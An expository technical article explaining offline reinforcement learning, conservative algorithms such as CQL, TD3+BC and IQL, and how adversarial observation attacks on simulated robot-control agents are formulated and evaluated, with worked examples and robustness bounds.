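# Observation attacks on agents trained by offline reinforcement learning

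## Offline reinforcement learning and the attacker who alters observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback. At each time step the agent receives a description of its surroundings, the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward, a single number that grades the step. For a simulated walking robot the state holds joint angles and speeds, the action sets the torque at each joint, and the reward grows with forward speed. The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of the rewards over a run. During training, later rewards count for less:

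return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Test results normally give the plain sum.

Most agents in this literature consist of two neural networks. The actor, also called the policy and written π, maps a state to an action. The critic, also called the Q-function and written Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the actor from then on. Training alternates between fitting the critic to the current actor and shifting the actor towards actions with higher estimates. After training, the agent usually uses only the actor.

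An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions and never acts in the environment during training, whereas an online agent gathers its own data by acting as it learns. Each transition consists of a state, the action that some controller took there, the reward and the next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists healthcare, education and robotics among the fields that could use the method. A hospital, for example, may hold years of treatment records but cannot let an untrained program experiment on patients. The controller that produced the records, which may be a person, a hand-written program or another agent, is called the behaviour policy. The dataset's coverage is how much of the space of possible states and actions it contains.

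An observation attack is a small, deliberate change to what a deployed agent observes, without any change to the true state of the environment. Researchers had studied such attacks on agents trained online for several years before *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Robust Policy* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) examined them in agents trained offline. Their work raises the question of whether learning from a fixed dataset makes an agent easier to mislead. Understanding their arguments requires knowing what goes wrong in offline training even without an attack.

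### Overestimation and conservatism

To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) and moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the dataset, but π(s′) is the action the current actor would take in s′, and the dataset may contain nothing like it. For such out-of-distribution actions, the critic extrapolates, with no data to correct its estimate.

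Extrapolated value estimates can be too high or too low, but the errors don't cancel, because the actor moves towards actions with high estimates and so settles on those whose estimates are too high by accident. The inflated estimate then enters the target for the preceding state, and from there the targets for earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the underlying fault extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. To show its effects, they trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on recorded data from a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned side by side from the same growing store of transitions, but only one acted in the simulator. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the dataset held a million transitions from an expert controller. The agent soon drifted to actions the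 expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

If the critic overrates an action during online training, the agent tries the action, receives a lower reward than expected, and the new transition pulls the estimate down. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error can even help online training by prompting exploration. An offline agent cannot try the action, so the overestimate remains.

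The general remedy is conservatism, which means keeping the policy near the dataset's actions or lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite environment without randomness, this error vanishes exactly when the policy keeps to state-action pairs in the dataset. A robot with continuous joint angles never visits the same state twice, so practical algorithms can only approximate that condition. Five approaches recur in the work on observation attacks.

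BCQ, the algorithm from the same 2018 paper, trains a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones in a given state. A second network adjusts each proposal within a narrow range, and the critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. The critic therefore still runs at deployment, so an altered observation reaches more than one network.

TD3+BC adds one term to the actor's objective in TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm. The term penalises the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded action, so the actor is trained both to choose high-value actions and to imitate the dataset. As *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, TD3+BC does this without an explicit model of the behaviour policy, which makes it much simpler than BCQ.

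Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes how the critic is trained and does not constrain the actor directly. It adds a loss term that raises the critic's value estimates for state-action pairs in the dataset and lowers them for actions the dataset lacks. An actor trained with this critic therefore tends to choose actions similar to those in the dataset.

During training, IQL (implicit Q-learning) never evaluates the critic on actions outside the dataset. It fits a value for each state from recorded actions alone, using an asymmetric loss that pulls the value towards those of the better actions, and uses this state value in the critic's target. The actor then imitates the dataset, with more weight on actions whose estimated value exceeds the state's value.

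Q-ensembles train many critics instead of one. SAC-N, an extension of the online algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), uses the lowest estimate among N critics in its target. The critics' estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce. If three critics estimate an unfamiliar action's value at 90, 200 and 340, for example, the target uses 90. EDAC adds a term that makes the critics' gradients differ, so that a smaller ensemble produces enough disagreement.

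All five change how the agent treats unfamiliar actions, but in their basic form none includes anything designed to handle falsified observations.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning normally describes an environment as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule p that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker to this picture and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker is a function ν that takes the true state s and returns an altered state ŝ = ν(s). The altered state must lie in a permitted set B(s), which in their experiments is

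B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The number ε is the attack budget. The attacker may move every coordinate of the observation at once, each by up to ε.

Suppose a two-legged robot's state consists of 17 numbers, one of which is the lean of its torso. The lean is currently 0.40 on a normalised scale, and ε is 0.05. In one time step, the attacker reads the true state s and chooses a false state ŝ, in which the lean can be anything from 0.35 to 0.45 and the other 16 numbers can vary similarly. The actor receives ŝ and outputs the action a = π(ŝ), which might be a push-off slightly too weak for the robot's true lean. The simulator applies this action to the true state, where the lean is still 0.40, and computes the next state from p(s′ | s, a). The reward also depends on the true state and the action. The attacker then repeats the process from the new true state.

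The attack's physical effects accumulate, but the errors in the observations do not, because the attacker starts from the true observation at each step. After a few dozen pushes of the wrong strength, the robot may be so far off balance that even an unattacked actor could not recover.

Two related models differ in what they let an attacker do. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state and the adversary alters the dynamics, for example by changing the mass of a limb. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees noisy observations, but the noise follows fixed probabilities, so it cannot represent an attacker who always picks the worst observation for the agent.

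For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues showed that the strongest attacker has a well-defined effect. The value of each state under that attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

where the action comes from π(· | ŝ) and the next state from the true s. Repeated application of this equation converges to a single answer, at least in principle; for a robot with a continuous state space nobody can carry out the minimisation exactly, and practical attacks approximate it.

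In the paper's three-state toy example, the best policy without an attacker takes one action in the first state and a different action in the other two. An attacker who disguises the first state as the second, and the second and third as the first, makes this policy choose wrongly in every state, so it receives no reward. A policy that ignores the observation and acts at random is unaffected by the attack and receives some reward. The paper uses a related construction to prove that, under attack, there may be no single policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state can lower the value of another. It also bounds the lost return by how far the policy's action distribution can shift within B(s), a bound that matters for later arguments about smoothness.

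The 2020 analysis assumes an attacker who follows a fixed rule, with no memory of earlier steps. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same process but allows the attacker to choose at random among false states. This does not make the attacker stronger, because the optimal attacker against a fixed policy is deterministic. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) still uses the definition, with the same limit per coordinate, but its method is for agents that can interact with the environment, and it leaves offline data out of scope.

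### What the attacker knows, and how the false numbers get in

The process above specifies what an attacker may change, but not how the attacker finds a harmful change. That depends on the attacker's access to the agent's networks.

An attacker with access to both the actor and the critic can search for the false state that leads the actor to the action with the lowest estimated value. An attacker with access to only the actor can search for the false state that changes the action most, on the assumption that a very different action is probably worse. An attacker with access to neither can add random noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested all three kinds of attack and a hybrid, in which the attacker watches the agent act for a limited time, trains its own critic on that behavior, and then attacks using that critic and the agent's actor.

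Security researchers use the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box for full, partial and no knowledge of a model, but these categories are less distinct than the terms suggest. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, reports that false observations computed against one algorithm often harm agents trained with another. An attacker without the victim's networks could therefore train a substitute, compute false observations against it, and use them on the victim. Offline agents might be unusually exposed to this, since anyone who obtains a copy of the dataset can train a substitute on the same records. However, the survey's evidence that attacks transfer between agents comes from game-playing agents trained online.

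An observation attack requires some way to change observations before they reach the actor, regardless of what the attacker knows about the networks. The attacker could spoof a sensor, for example by using a transmitter near a vehicle to imitate satellite-positioning signals and shift its apparent location. An attacker who compromised the data link between sensor and controller could rewrite readings in transit. Malicious software on the controller could also alter the readings, although an intruder with that much control could often change the action directly instead.

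These routes remain hypothetical for offline agents. The experiments alter an array of numbers inside a simulator. The experiments also assume that the attacker knows the true state exactly, controls every coordinate, and has time to compute a new false observation at every step. A person who spoofs one sensor from the roadside has none of these advantages. Zhang and colleagues give a different reason to study the worst case. Real sensors drift and misread, and an agent that withstands the worst error of size ε will withstand any ordinary error of that size. Their example is a car that steers into a wall because its GPS position is slightly off, with no attacker involved.

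Tampering with the training dataset, known as poisoning, is a separate threat that acts before deployment.

### Simulated robots, datasets and scores

Nearly all the measurements come from a few locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each, the agent controls the joints of a simple body and earns reward mainly for moving forward.

| Task | Body | Numbers in an observation | Return of random policy | Return of expert policy |
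|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a plane | 11 | −20.27 | 3234.3 |
| HalfCheetah | two legs and a long trunk, moves in a plane | 17 | −280.18 | 12135.0 |
| Walker2d | two legs and an upright torso, moves in a plane | 17 | 1.63 | 4592.3 |
| Ant | four legs, moves in three dimensions | 111 | – | – |

The observations consist mostly of positions, joint angles and their velocities; Ant's list is long because it also includes contact forces. The tasks differ in when a run ends, which affects every result under attack. A run of Hopper or Walker2d ends when the body falls, so a single fall loses all the reward that would have followed. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so its run can continue to the end even if the body is moving badly.

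The datasets come from D4RL, a public benchmark that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built for offline learning. For the locomotion tasks, they trained an agent online with SAC and recorded its behavior at different stages. The "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy with random weights. "Medium" holds a million transitions from a policy whose training they stopped early. "Medium-replay" holds everything the agent experienced while training to that medium level. In the original release it was the smallest dataset, with about 200,000 transitions for Hopper and about 100,000 for each of the other two tasks with reference returns in the table. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists "expert" as the fifth type, which comes from an expert policy alone.

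The five datasets differ in coverage as well as in quality. Expert data contain excellent behaviour but cover a narrower range of states than medium-replay data, in which the behaviour is mediocre. An agent trained only on expert runs may have no examples of states in which the robot is about to fall.

Because returns differ so much between tasks, D4RL rescales them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

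Fu and colleagues report that BCQ, trained on Hopper's medium dataset, reached an average return of 1752.4. With the reference values from the table, the score is 100 × (1752.4 + 20.27) / (3234.3 + 20.27), or 54.5, which means the agent's return was a little over halfway from random to expert. On the same dataset, plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 29.0, and SAC trained offline with no conservatism scored 0.8, hardly better than random.

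Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100; BCQ reached 110.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data. A ten-point difference also represents a different raw return in each task, about 325 on Hopper and about 1,240 on HalfCheetah. The reference values have stayed in use, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same expert returns that Fu and colleagues used, so scores from different years are on the same scale. However, the datasets have gone through several versions, and scores on different versions of the same dataset may not match.

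Observations also need rescaling, because the attack budget ε is one number that applies to every coordinate, and the coordinates come in different units. Suppose a knee angle typically varies by 0.2 radians and the knee's speed by 4 radians per second. An ε of 0.1 on the raw numbers would let the attacker shift the angle by half its normal variation but the speed by only a fortieth. Researchers therefore usually subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before they apply the limit. An ε of 0.1 then means a tenth of a standard deviation for every coordinate, which in this example is 0.02 radians for the angle and 0.4 radians per second for the speed. Zhang and colleagues set their budgets on normalised states, at 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.2 for Ant. Yang and colleagues followed them when they attacked an offline agent on Walker2d with budgets of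 up to 0.15.

Normalisation makes the coordinates of one observation comparable, but it does less for comparisons across tasks and datasets. If an attacker changes every coordinate by the full ε, the altered state lies at a straight-line distance of ε√n from the true one, where n is the number of coordinates. This distance is about 3.3ε for Hopper and 10.5ε for Ant. If the standard deviations come from the training data, the same ε also allows a smaller physical change for an agent trained on narrow expert runs than for one trained on varied data, because the expert's joints move within a smaller range.

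## How an observation attack is computed

Each attack has its own rule for choosing a false observation within the budget. A two-number example shows how several of these rules differ. Let the observation be (x, y) = (0.2, −0.1), and let the actor be

a = 3x − 4y

Without an attack, the action is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The budget ε is 0.05 for each coordinate.

### Random noise

An attacker who knows only the scale of the observations can add noise. Yang and colleagues drew each false observation uniformly from the permitted set:

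ŝᵢ = sᵢ + uᵢ, with each uᵢ uniform between −ε and ε

Nguyen and colleagues used a normal distribution with standard deviation ε instead:

ŝ = s + N(0, ε)

Their formula does not clip the normal noise at ε, which is its standard deviation, so each coordinate exceeds the budget about 32% of the time. For an observation of 17 numbers, fewer than one draw in 600 would keep every coordinate within the budget. The two random attacks therefore differ in strength at the same ε.

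In the example, uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.05/√3, or about 0.029, in each coordinate. The actor multiplies the two errors by 3 and −4, so the action's standard deviation is 0.029 × √(3² + 4²), or about 0.14. An attacker who knows the actor can move the action much further by choosing the signs of the errors. Raising x by 0.05 and lowering y by 0.05 together increase the action by 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The opposite changes decrease it by 0.35.

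The gap between the effects of an attack and random noise widens as the number of inputs grows. If d inputs all carry the same weight w, an attacker can shift the action by dwε, while uniform noise shifts it by a standard deviation of wε√(d/3). The ratio is √(3d), which is about 7 for 17 inputs and 18 for Ant's 111. Real actors weight their inputs unequally, which narrows the gap. But random errors change direction from one step to the next, so their effects partly cancel. An attacker can keep pushing the same way until the robot falls. A test with random noise can therefore badly understate the danger.

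### The action-difference attack

An attacker who has only the actor looks for the largest change in the action. If the actor outputs a single action, the attack is

choose ŝ in B(s) to maximise ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖²

Some actors output a probability distribution over actions. The attacker then maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the distribution is normal with mean π(s) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, this amounts to maximising

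(π(ŝ) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(ŝ) − π(s))

The matrix gives more weight to shifts in joints where the agent's action normally varies little. Yang and colleagues averaged the KL divergence in both directions because its value generally depends on which distribution comes first.

The attack's justification is the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved on lost return:

largest loss in value ≤ α × largest shift in the action distribution within B(s)

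where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward in absolute size. The bound guarantees that a small shift does little harm, but not that a large shift does much. It is also loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the values with and without an attack can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound therefore tells us nothing unless the attacker can shift the action distribution by less than about 1%, on a scale where 100% means no overlap.

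### The critic attack

A very different action may also be a better one. Suppose the true value of an action in the example is −(a − 1.2)², so the best action is 1.2 and the agent's usual choice of 1.0 is slightly too low. The action-difference attack can produce either 0.65 or 1.35, since both are 0.35 away from 1.0. But 1.35 is closer to the best action than 1.0 is, so one of the attack's two equally good outcomes would help the agent.

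The critic attack resolves the tie by using the estimated value of the action:

choose ŝ in B(s) to minimise Q(s, π(ŝ))

The attack feeds the false state ŝ to the actor and the true state s to the critic, because the action will take effect in the true state. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version that gave both the false state, and found that the corrected attack succeeded more often. For agents with several critics, Yang and colleagues averaged the critics' estimates.

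With an accurate critic, the attack in the example produces 0.65. But suppose the critic is wrong and places the best action at 0.8, so that its estimate is −(a − 0.8)²:

| Action | True value | Wrong critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.3025 | −0.0225 |
| 1.00 (no attack) | −0.0400 | −0.0400 |
| 1.35 | −0.0225 | −0.3025 |

The attacker now chooses 1.35, the action with the lowest estimate, and the agent does better than it would have without an attack. The critic's error moves the best action by only 0.4, but it reverses the direction of the attack because the agent's usual action lies between the true best action and the estimated one.

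The critic attack also requires more access than the action-difference attack, because an attacker who copies the deployed program may not find a critic in it unless the agent still uses one, as BCQ does.

### A critic fitted at test time

Nguyen and colleagues argued that an attacker should not trust an offline agent's own critic. Their hybrid attack, which they call the "robust critic attack", fits a new critic, Q_R, to 10,000 transitions from the test environment. The attacker adjusts Q_R to reduce

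average of [r + γ Q_R(s′, a′) − Q_R(s, a)]² + λ × average of the largest [Q_R(s, â) − Q_R(s, a)]² for â near a

The first term fits the critic to the observed rewards. Here a′ is the action the agent actually took in the next state, so the target never depends on an action missing from the recording. This avoids the extrapolation that inflates values in offline training. The second term penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, Zhang and colleagues found, a critic could show steep drops in value that did not exist, and send the attacker towards them. They had introduced the same loss in 2020 under the name Robust Sarsa. Once the new critic is ready, the attack proceeds as before:

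choose ŝ in B(s) to minimise Q_R(s, π(ŝ))

Nguyen and colleagues rank this as the strongest of their four attacks when they combine the results across tasks, but the individual results are less consistent. Against TD3+BC, they tested three robots with three datasets each, and the new critic gave a stronger attack than the agent's own critic in only four of the nine cases: all three for HalfCheetah and one for Walker2d. This may be partly because of the recording used to train the new critic. Its ten thousand transitions are 1% of a typical D4RL medium dataset. A recording of an agent that always takes the same action in a given state also doesn't show what other actions would have earned there, so the new critic must infer their values from similar states.

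### Two ways of searching

When the actor is a neural network, no formula gives the worst false observation directly, so the attacker has to search for it. Yang and colleagues used two search methods and applied both to the action-difference and critic attacks.

The first method draws 50 false observations uniformly from the permitted set, passes each through the actor, and keeps the one that scores worst for the agent. It needs no gradients, but it works poorly when there are many coordinates. In the two-number example, the best of 50 draws would lower the action by about 0.29 on average, out of a possible 0.35. With 17 equally weighted inputs, it would achieve only about 30% of the possible shift, because a random draw rarely moves most coordinates far in the right direction.

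The second method is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts at a point in the permitted set, computes how the objective changes with each coordinate, takes a small step in the harmful direction, and moves any coordinate that has passed its limit back to that limit. The attacker then repeats this from the new point. Yang and colleagues ran 10 steps of size ε/10 from each of 20 random starting points and kept the most harmful result.

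The critic attack computes its gradient by multiplying the rate at which the estimated value changes with the action by the rate at which the action changes with the observation. In the example with the accurate critic, the value rises by 0.4 per unit of action at a = 1.0. The action rises by 3 per unit of x and falls by 4 per unit of y, so the gradient is (1.2, −1.6). Steps against this gradient lower x and raise y until the observation reaches (0.15, −0.05), where the action is 0.65.

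The starting point matters especially for the action-difference attack. The difference is zero at the true observation and cannot be negative, so the gradient there is zero, and a plain gradient search that starts there never moves. Random starting points avoid this. Zhang and colleagues instead added random noise to the gradient steps, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

Yang and colleagues found that the gradient search reduced returns more than the best of 50 samples did. It also needs more computation, with 200 gradient steps for each action the agent takes. Nguyen and colleagues used five steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.05, just enough to move a coordinate from its true value to its limit. The same attack with the same ε may therefore differ in strength between papers.

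Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, proposed a milder version of the sampling method. It draws several false observations from the noise that a real sensor might produce, then chooses one with probability proportional to

exp(−Q(s, π(ŝ)) / α)

Here α is a temperature that sets the attack's severity. It is unrelated to the α in the bound above. At a low temperature the attack nearly always selects the worst sample, while at a high one it leaves the noise almost unchanged. A tester can vary α to study errors between ordinary sensor noise and the worst case.

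### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Even a perfect critic estimates the return as if the agent will act undisturbed after the current step. As Nakanishi and colleagues explain, the critic attack therefore measures the damage from one false observation but not from the series that follows. A slightly bad action now might put the robot in a position where the next false observation makes it fall, and the critic's estimate would not reflect this.

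SA-RL, the attack from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, addresses this by training the attacker as a reinforcement-learning agent. At each step:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program adds Δ to s and clips the result to the permitted set, which gives ŝ.
3. The victim acts on ŝ, and the environment returns a reward r and the next true state.
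4. The attacker receives −r as its own reward.

A standard algorithm then updates the attacker's network to increase its own return, which means reducing the victim's:

choose the attacker ν to minimise the expected value of r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The victim stays fixed, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and needs neither its weights nor its gradients. Against agents trained online on Ant and HalfCheetah, SA-RL made the robots move backwards and earn negative returns, whereas Robust Sarsa had mostly stopped them from moving. The paper also used a small grid world to show that the weakness does not come only from neural networks. The agent's policy there was an exact table, and an attacker who could misreport the agent's position by one cell led it into traps repeatedly.

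However, SA-RL requires the attacker to run the victim many times and see the reward at each step. Whatever prevented the victim from being trained online would also hinder the attacker, unless a good simulator were available.

PA-AD splits the attacker's task in two. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning chooses the direction in which to push the victim's action, and an "actor" then computes a false observation that pushes it that way. This "actor" is an optimisation procedure, not the victim's policy network. The split helps when observations are images, since the director does not have to learn a separate change for every pixel. However, the attacker needs access to the victim's policy to compute the false observation.

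Most of these attacks keep the same budget at every step, although the same error can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. For example, a false reading could make a safe crossing impossible for an agent on a narrow bridge (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Their method chooses the direction of the change separately from its size, which it sets for each state using a learned critic. They designed it to train robust agents without making the task impossible, so it limits the damage instead of maximising it.

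### Attacks computed on a substitute

An attacker without access to the victim's networks computes the same attack on a substitute agent's actor and critic:

choose ŝ in B(s) to minimise Q_sub(s, π_sub(ŝ))

Whether the attack succeeds against the real victim depends on how similarly the two actors respond to changes in the observation. In the example, suppose the substitute actor is a = 2x − 5y and its critic correctly rates lower actions as worse. The actor's weights are wrong, but because their signs are right, the attacker still lowers x and raises y, and the victim's action falls by the full 0.35. If the substitute is instead a = 2x + y, the attacker lowers both coordinates, and the victim's action rises by 0.05, which slightly improves it.

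Two networks trained on the same dataset may respond differently to small changes in an observation, particularly where the dataset has few examples. The 2021 SA-RL experiments on walking robots included an earlier black-box attack called Snooping. Against ordinary agents trained online, Snooping did slightly more damage than the action-difference attack on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but no more than random noise on Hopper. Denying an attacker access to the networks is therefore not a dependable protection.

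### Steering the agent towards a chosen behaviour

All the attacks above try to lower the victim's return or change its actions as much as possible. An attacker may instead want the victim to behave in a specific way. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack on the return might only keep the robot away from the coins, whereas a targeted attack could make it walk into the bomb.

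RAT first trains a separate "intention policy" that performs the desired behaviour. A judge compares pairs of short recordings and marks which one looks more like that behaviour. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the intention policy learns from the reward model. In the experiments the judge was a program, which supplied between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task in the main robot-arm tests. RAT meanwhile trains an attacker to make the victim act like the intention policy, by reducing

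average over states of h(s) × KL( π(· | ŝ) ‖ π_int(· | s) )

The first distribution contains the victim's actions under attack, and the second contains the actions of the intention policy in the true state. Another network produces the weight h(s) by learning which states matter most to the attack.

The budget still limits what the attacker can achieve in one step. In the two-number example, the attacker can produce any action between 0.65 and 1.35, so it can reach a target of 0.9 but not 0.5. Over many steps, though, small changes can take the robot somewhere it would never have gone without the attack.

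Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms that had learned online with SAC. In some tests, they tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window it had learned to open. In the others, they tried to make it move an object to the wrong place. RAT's average success rate ranged from 72.5% to 99% across the 16 tests, while that of random noise never exceeded 5.5%. SA-RL did better than RAT in two of the tests when it received the true reward for the target behaviour instead of learned preferences. Most of RAT's effect came from the intention policy. Without it, success on one drawer task fell from 99.1% to 21.7%.

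They also attacked Decision Transformers, offline agents that treat control as sequence prediction and output the next action from the preceding states and actions and a desired return. The victims were expert-level models trained on D4RL data. Under attack, the HalfCheetah model ran backwards and did a push-up, and the Walker2d model stood on one foot and appeared to dance. The paper includes images of these four behaviours, but its table of success rates covers only the SAC agents. It therefore shows that an attacker can steer an offline agent in this way, but not how reliably the attack works or whether an online agent would be harder to steer.

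### Why a failed critic attack does not prove robustness

When a critic attack barely reduces an offline agent's return, the agent may be robust, or the critic's estimates may have steered the attack in the wrong direction, as in the example where the critic placed the best action at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack may also be weak because the critic's estimates jump when the action changes slightly, or because its gradients give the search no useful direction.

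Their experiments with online agents show how large the mistake can be. An agent trained with the algorithm PPO on Walker2d had an average return of about 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under a critic attack, but only 914 under Robust Sarsa. Part of this gap arises because PPO learns the value of states but not of actions. The attacker using the critic attack could therefore only look for the false state with the lowest value, which does not measure how bad the resulting action would be in the true state. A tester who ran only the critic attack would still have concluded that the agent was almost immune.

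Offline critics are a further reason for doubt, because their errors go uncorrected and conservative training can deliberately distort their estimates. The action with the lowest estimate from a CQL critic may be unfamiliar rather than harmful. The Walker2d results of Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. CQL's normalised score, combined across three datasets, fell from 55.84 to 36.66 when the attack used the agent's own critic, and to 13.79 when the attacker fitted a new one. Against TD3+BC, however, the attack was stronger with the agent's own critic, which lowered the score to 43.69, compared with 48.15 for a new critic. Testing with a new critic is therefore a useful addition to testing with the agent's own critic, but does not replace it.

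The return under any one attack is at least as high as the return under the worst possible attack, apart from chance variation between runs. Researchers therefore usually run several attacks and report the lowest return. The SA-RL experiments used six types of attack, including hundreds of separately trained attackers for a single agent. If the agent filters its observations before acting, the attacker must take the filter into account. Otherwise, the test may measure only how well the filter handles an attack designed for a different agent.

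## Why a fixed dataset can leave an agent exposed

Neural networks that choose actions are often sensitive to small changes in their inputs, whether they learned offline or online. Offline training increases the danger only if it makes the network more sensitive or makes the resulting errors more harmful. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on lost return that holds for any policy, which helps to separate these two possibilities.

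### The bound on lost return

Let V(s) be the value of state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) its value under the strongest attacker within the budget. The theorem states that

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The constant α is the same as in the action-difference attack and equals 19,802 times the largest reward when γ = 0.99.

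The constant is so large because it depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward, so it has to allow for the possibility that any error might be irreversible. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it walks, which gives a discounted return of 100, and an attack makes it choose a wrong action 0.1% of the time. The distance is then 0.001, and the bound allows a loss of up to 19.8. If a wrong action earns −1 for that step and has no later effect, the true loss is only 0.2. But if the first wrong action makes the robot fall, and it earns −1 at every step from then on, the discounted number of good steps drops from 100 to 90.9. Each lost step reduces the return by 2, so the loss is 18.2, close to the limit.

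The bound is informative only for very small attack budgets. If the earlier actor, a = 3x − 4y, adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its action, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can shift the mean action by 0.35. This gives a distance of 0.27 and a bound of about 5,400 times the largest reward, which is far more than the agent could ever lose. In this example, ε must be below 0.002 for the bound to be useful. The bound is even looser for an actor without noise, such as TD3+BC's, because any change in its output makes the distance 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore analysed a version of such actors with noise added.

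The theorem is still useful for training. α does not depend on the policy, so training can lower the bound only by reducing the distance. Zhang and colleagues penalised a related measure, the KL divergence, at states the agent visited. The penalty raised an online agent's lowest return under attack on Walker2d from 914 to 2,468, although the same agent earned 4,912 without an attack. They could guarantee a return only when no attack within the budget could change any action. They achieved this in the video game Pong, but in another game, RoadRunner, they could certify only 47.5% of actions. They consider a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks.

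Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, call worst-case bounds of this kind potentially "overly pessimistic". They derive a version that averages the distance over the states the unattacked policy visits, instead of taking the maximum over all states. Another version replaces the distance with ε times a limit on the network's sensitivity, computed from its weights. Deleting weights cannot raise that limit. Both versions keep the factor α, and neither depends on how the policy was trained, so two actors with identical weights have the same guarantee even if one learned offline and the other online.

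### Fragility in agents trained online

Ordinary online training already produces very fragile agents. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested such agents under six attacks. On Walker2d, with ε = 0.05, the lowest average return under attack was 336, compared with 4,662 without an attack. On HalfCheetah, with ε = 0.15, it was −213, compared with 5,048. They attribute this to training stopping at a policy from which small adjustments no longer improve the return. That process does not favour policies that also withstand false observations.

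In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues traced this fragility to two sources, a network whose output changes sharply between similar observations and the task itself. In their example, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather but dangerous in fog, when the agent cannot tell exactly where it is. A smoother network would not remove this danger, because even a small steering error on the narrow bridge is fatal.

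A fixed dataset could affect both sources. If the behaviour policy always took the narrow bridge, the data would contain no crossings of the wide one, and a conservative algorithm would discourage the agent from trying it. Researchers have suggested four more specific ways that offline training might make an agent more fragile.

### Gaps between the recorded states

Training fits the actor and critic at the recorded states but leaves their outputs at other states largely unconstrained. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a false observation for which the network's output happens to be bad.

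Yang and colleagues looked for this problem in a CQL agent trained on Walker2d's medium dataset. They applied the action-difference attack to recorded states with budgets of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.14. For 2,560 transitions at each budget, they kept the recorded action a and computed the critic's estimate Q(ŝ, a) for the altered state ŝ. They plotted the estimates against one coordinate that summarised part of the variation among states, and larger budgets moved the curve further from the one without an attack. They also attacked the agent as it walked, with 100 budgets between 0 and 0.15, and its return fell markedly even under small changes.

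Yang and colleagues then trained CQL again with an added loss that smoothed its outputs. The new critic's estimates changed less under attack, and the agent kept more of its return, especially at the larger attack budgets. The same dataset could therefore produce a more or a less sensitive agent, and CQL's usual training objective had no term to prevent high sensitivity.

The demonstration doesn't show that the critic was wrong about the altered states, because the recorded action might have a different value if the robot really leaned as far as the false observation indicated. CQL also does not use its critic after training, so the critic's errors can harm the deployed agent only through what the actor learned from them. The test included no online agent, so it cannot show that offline training made the outputs less smooth.

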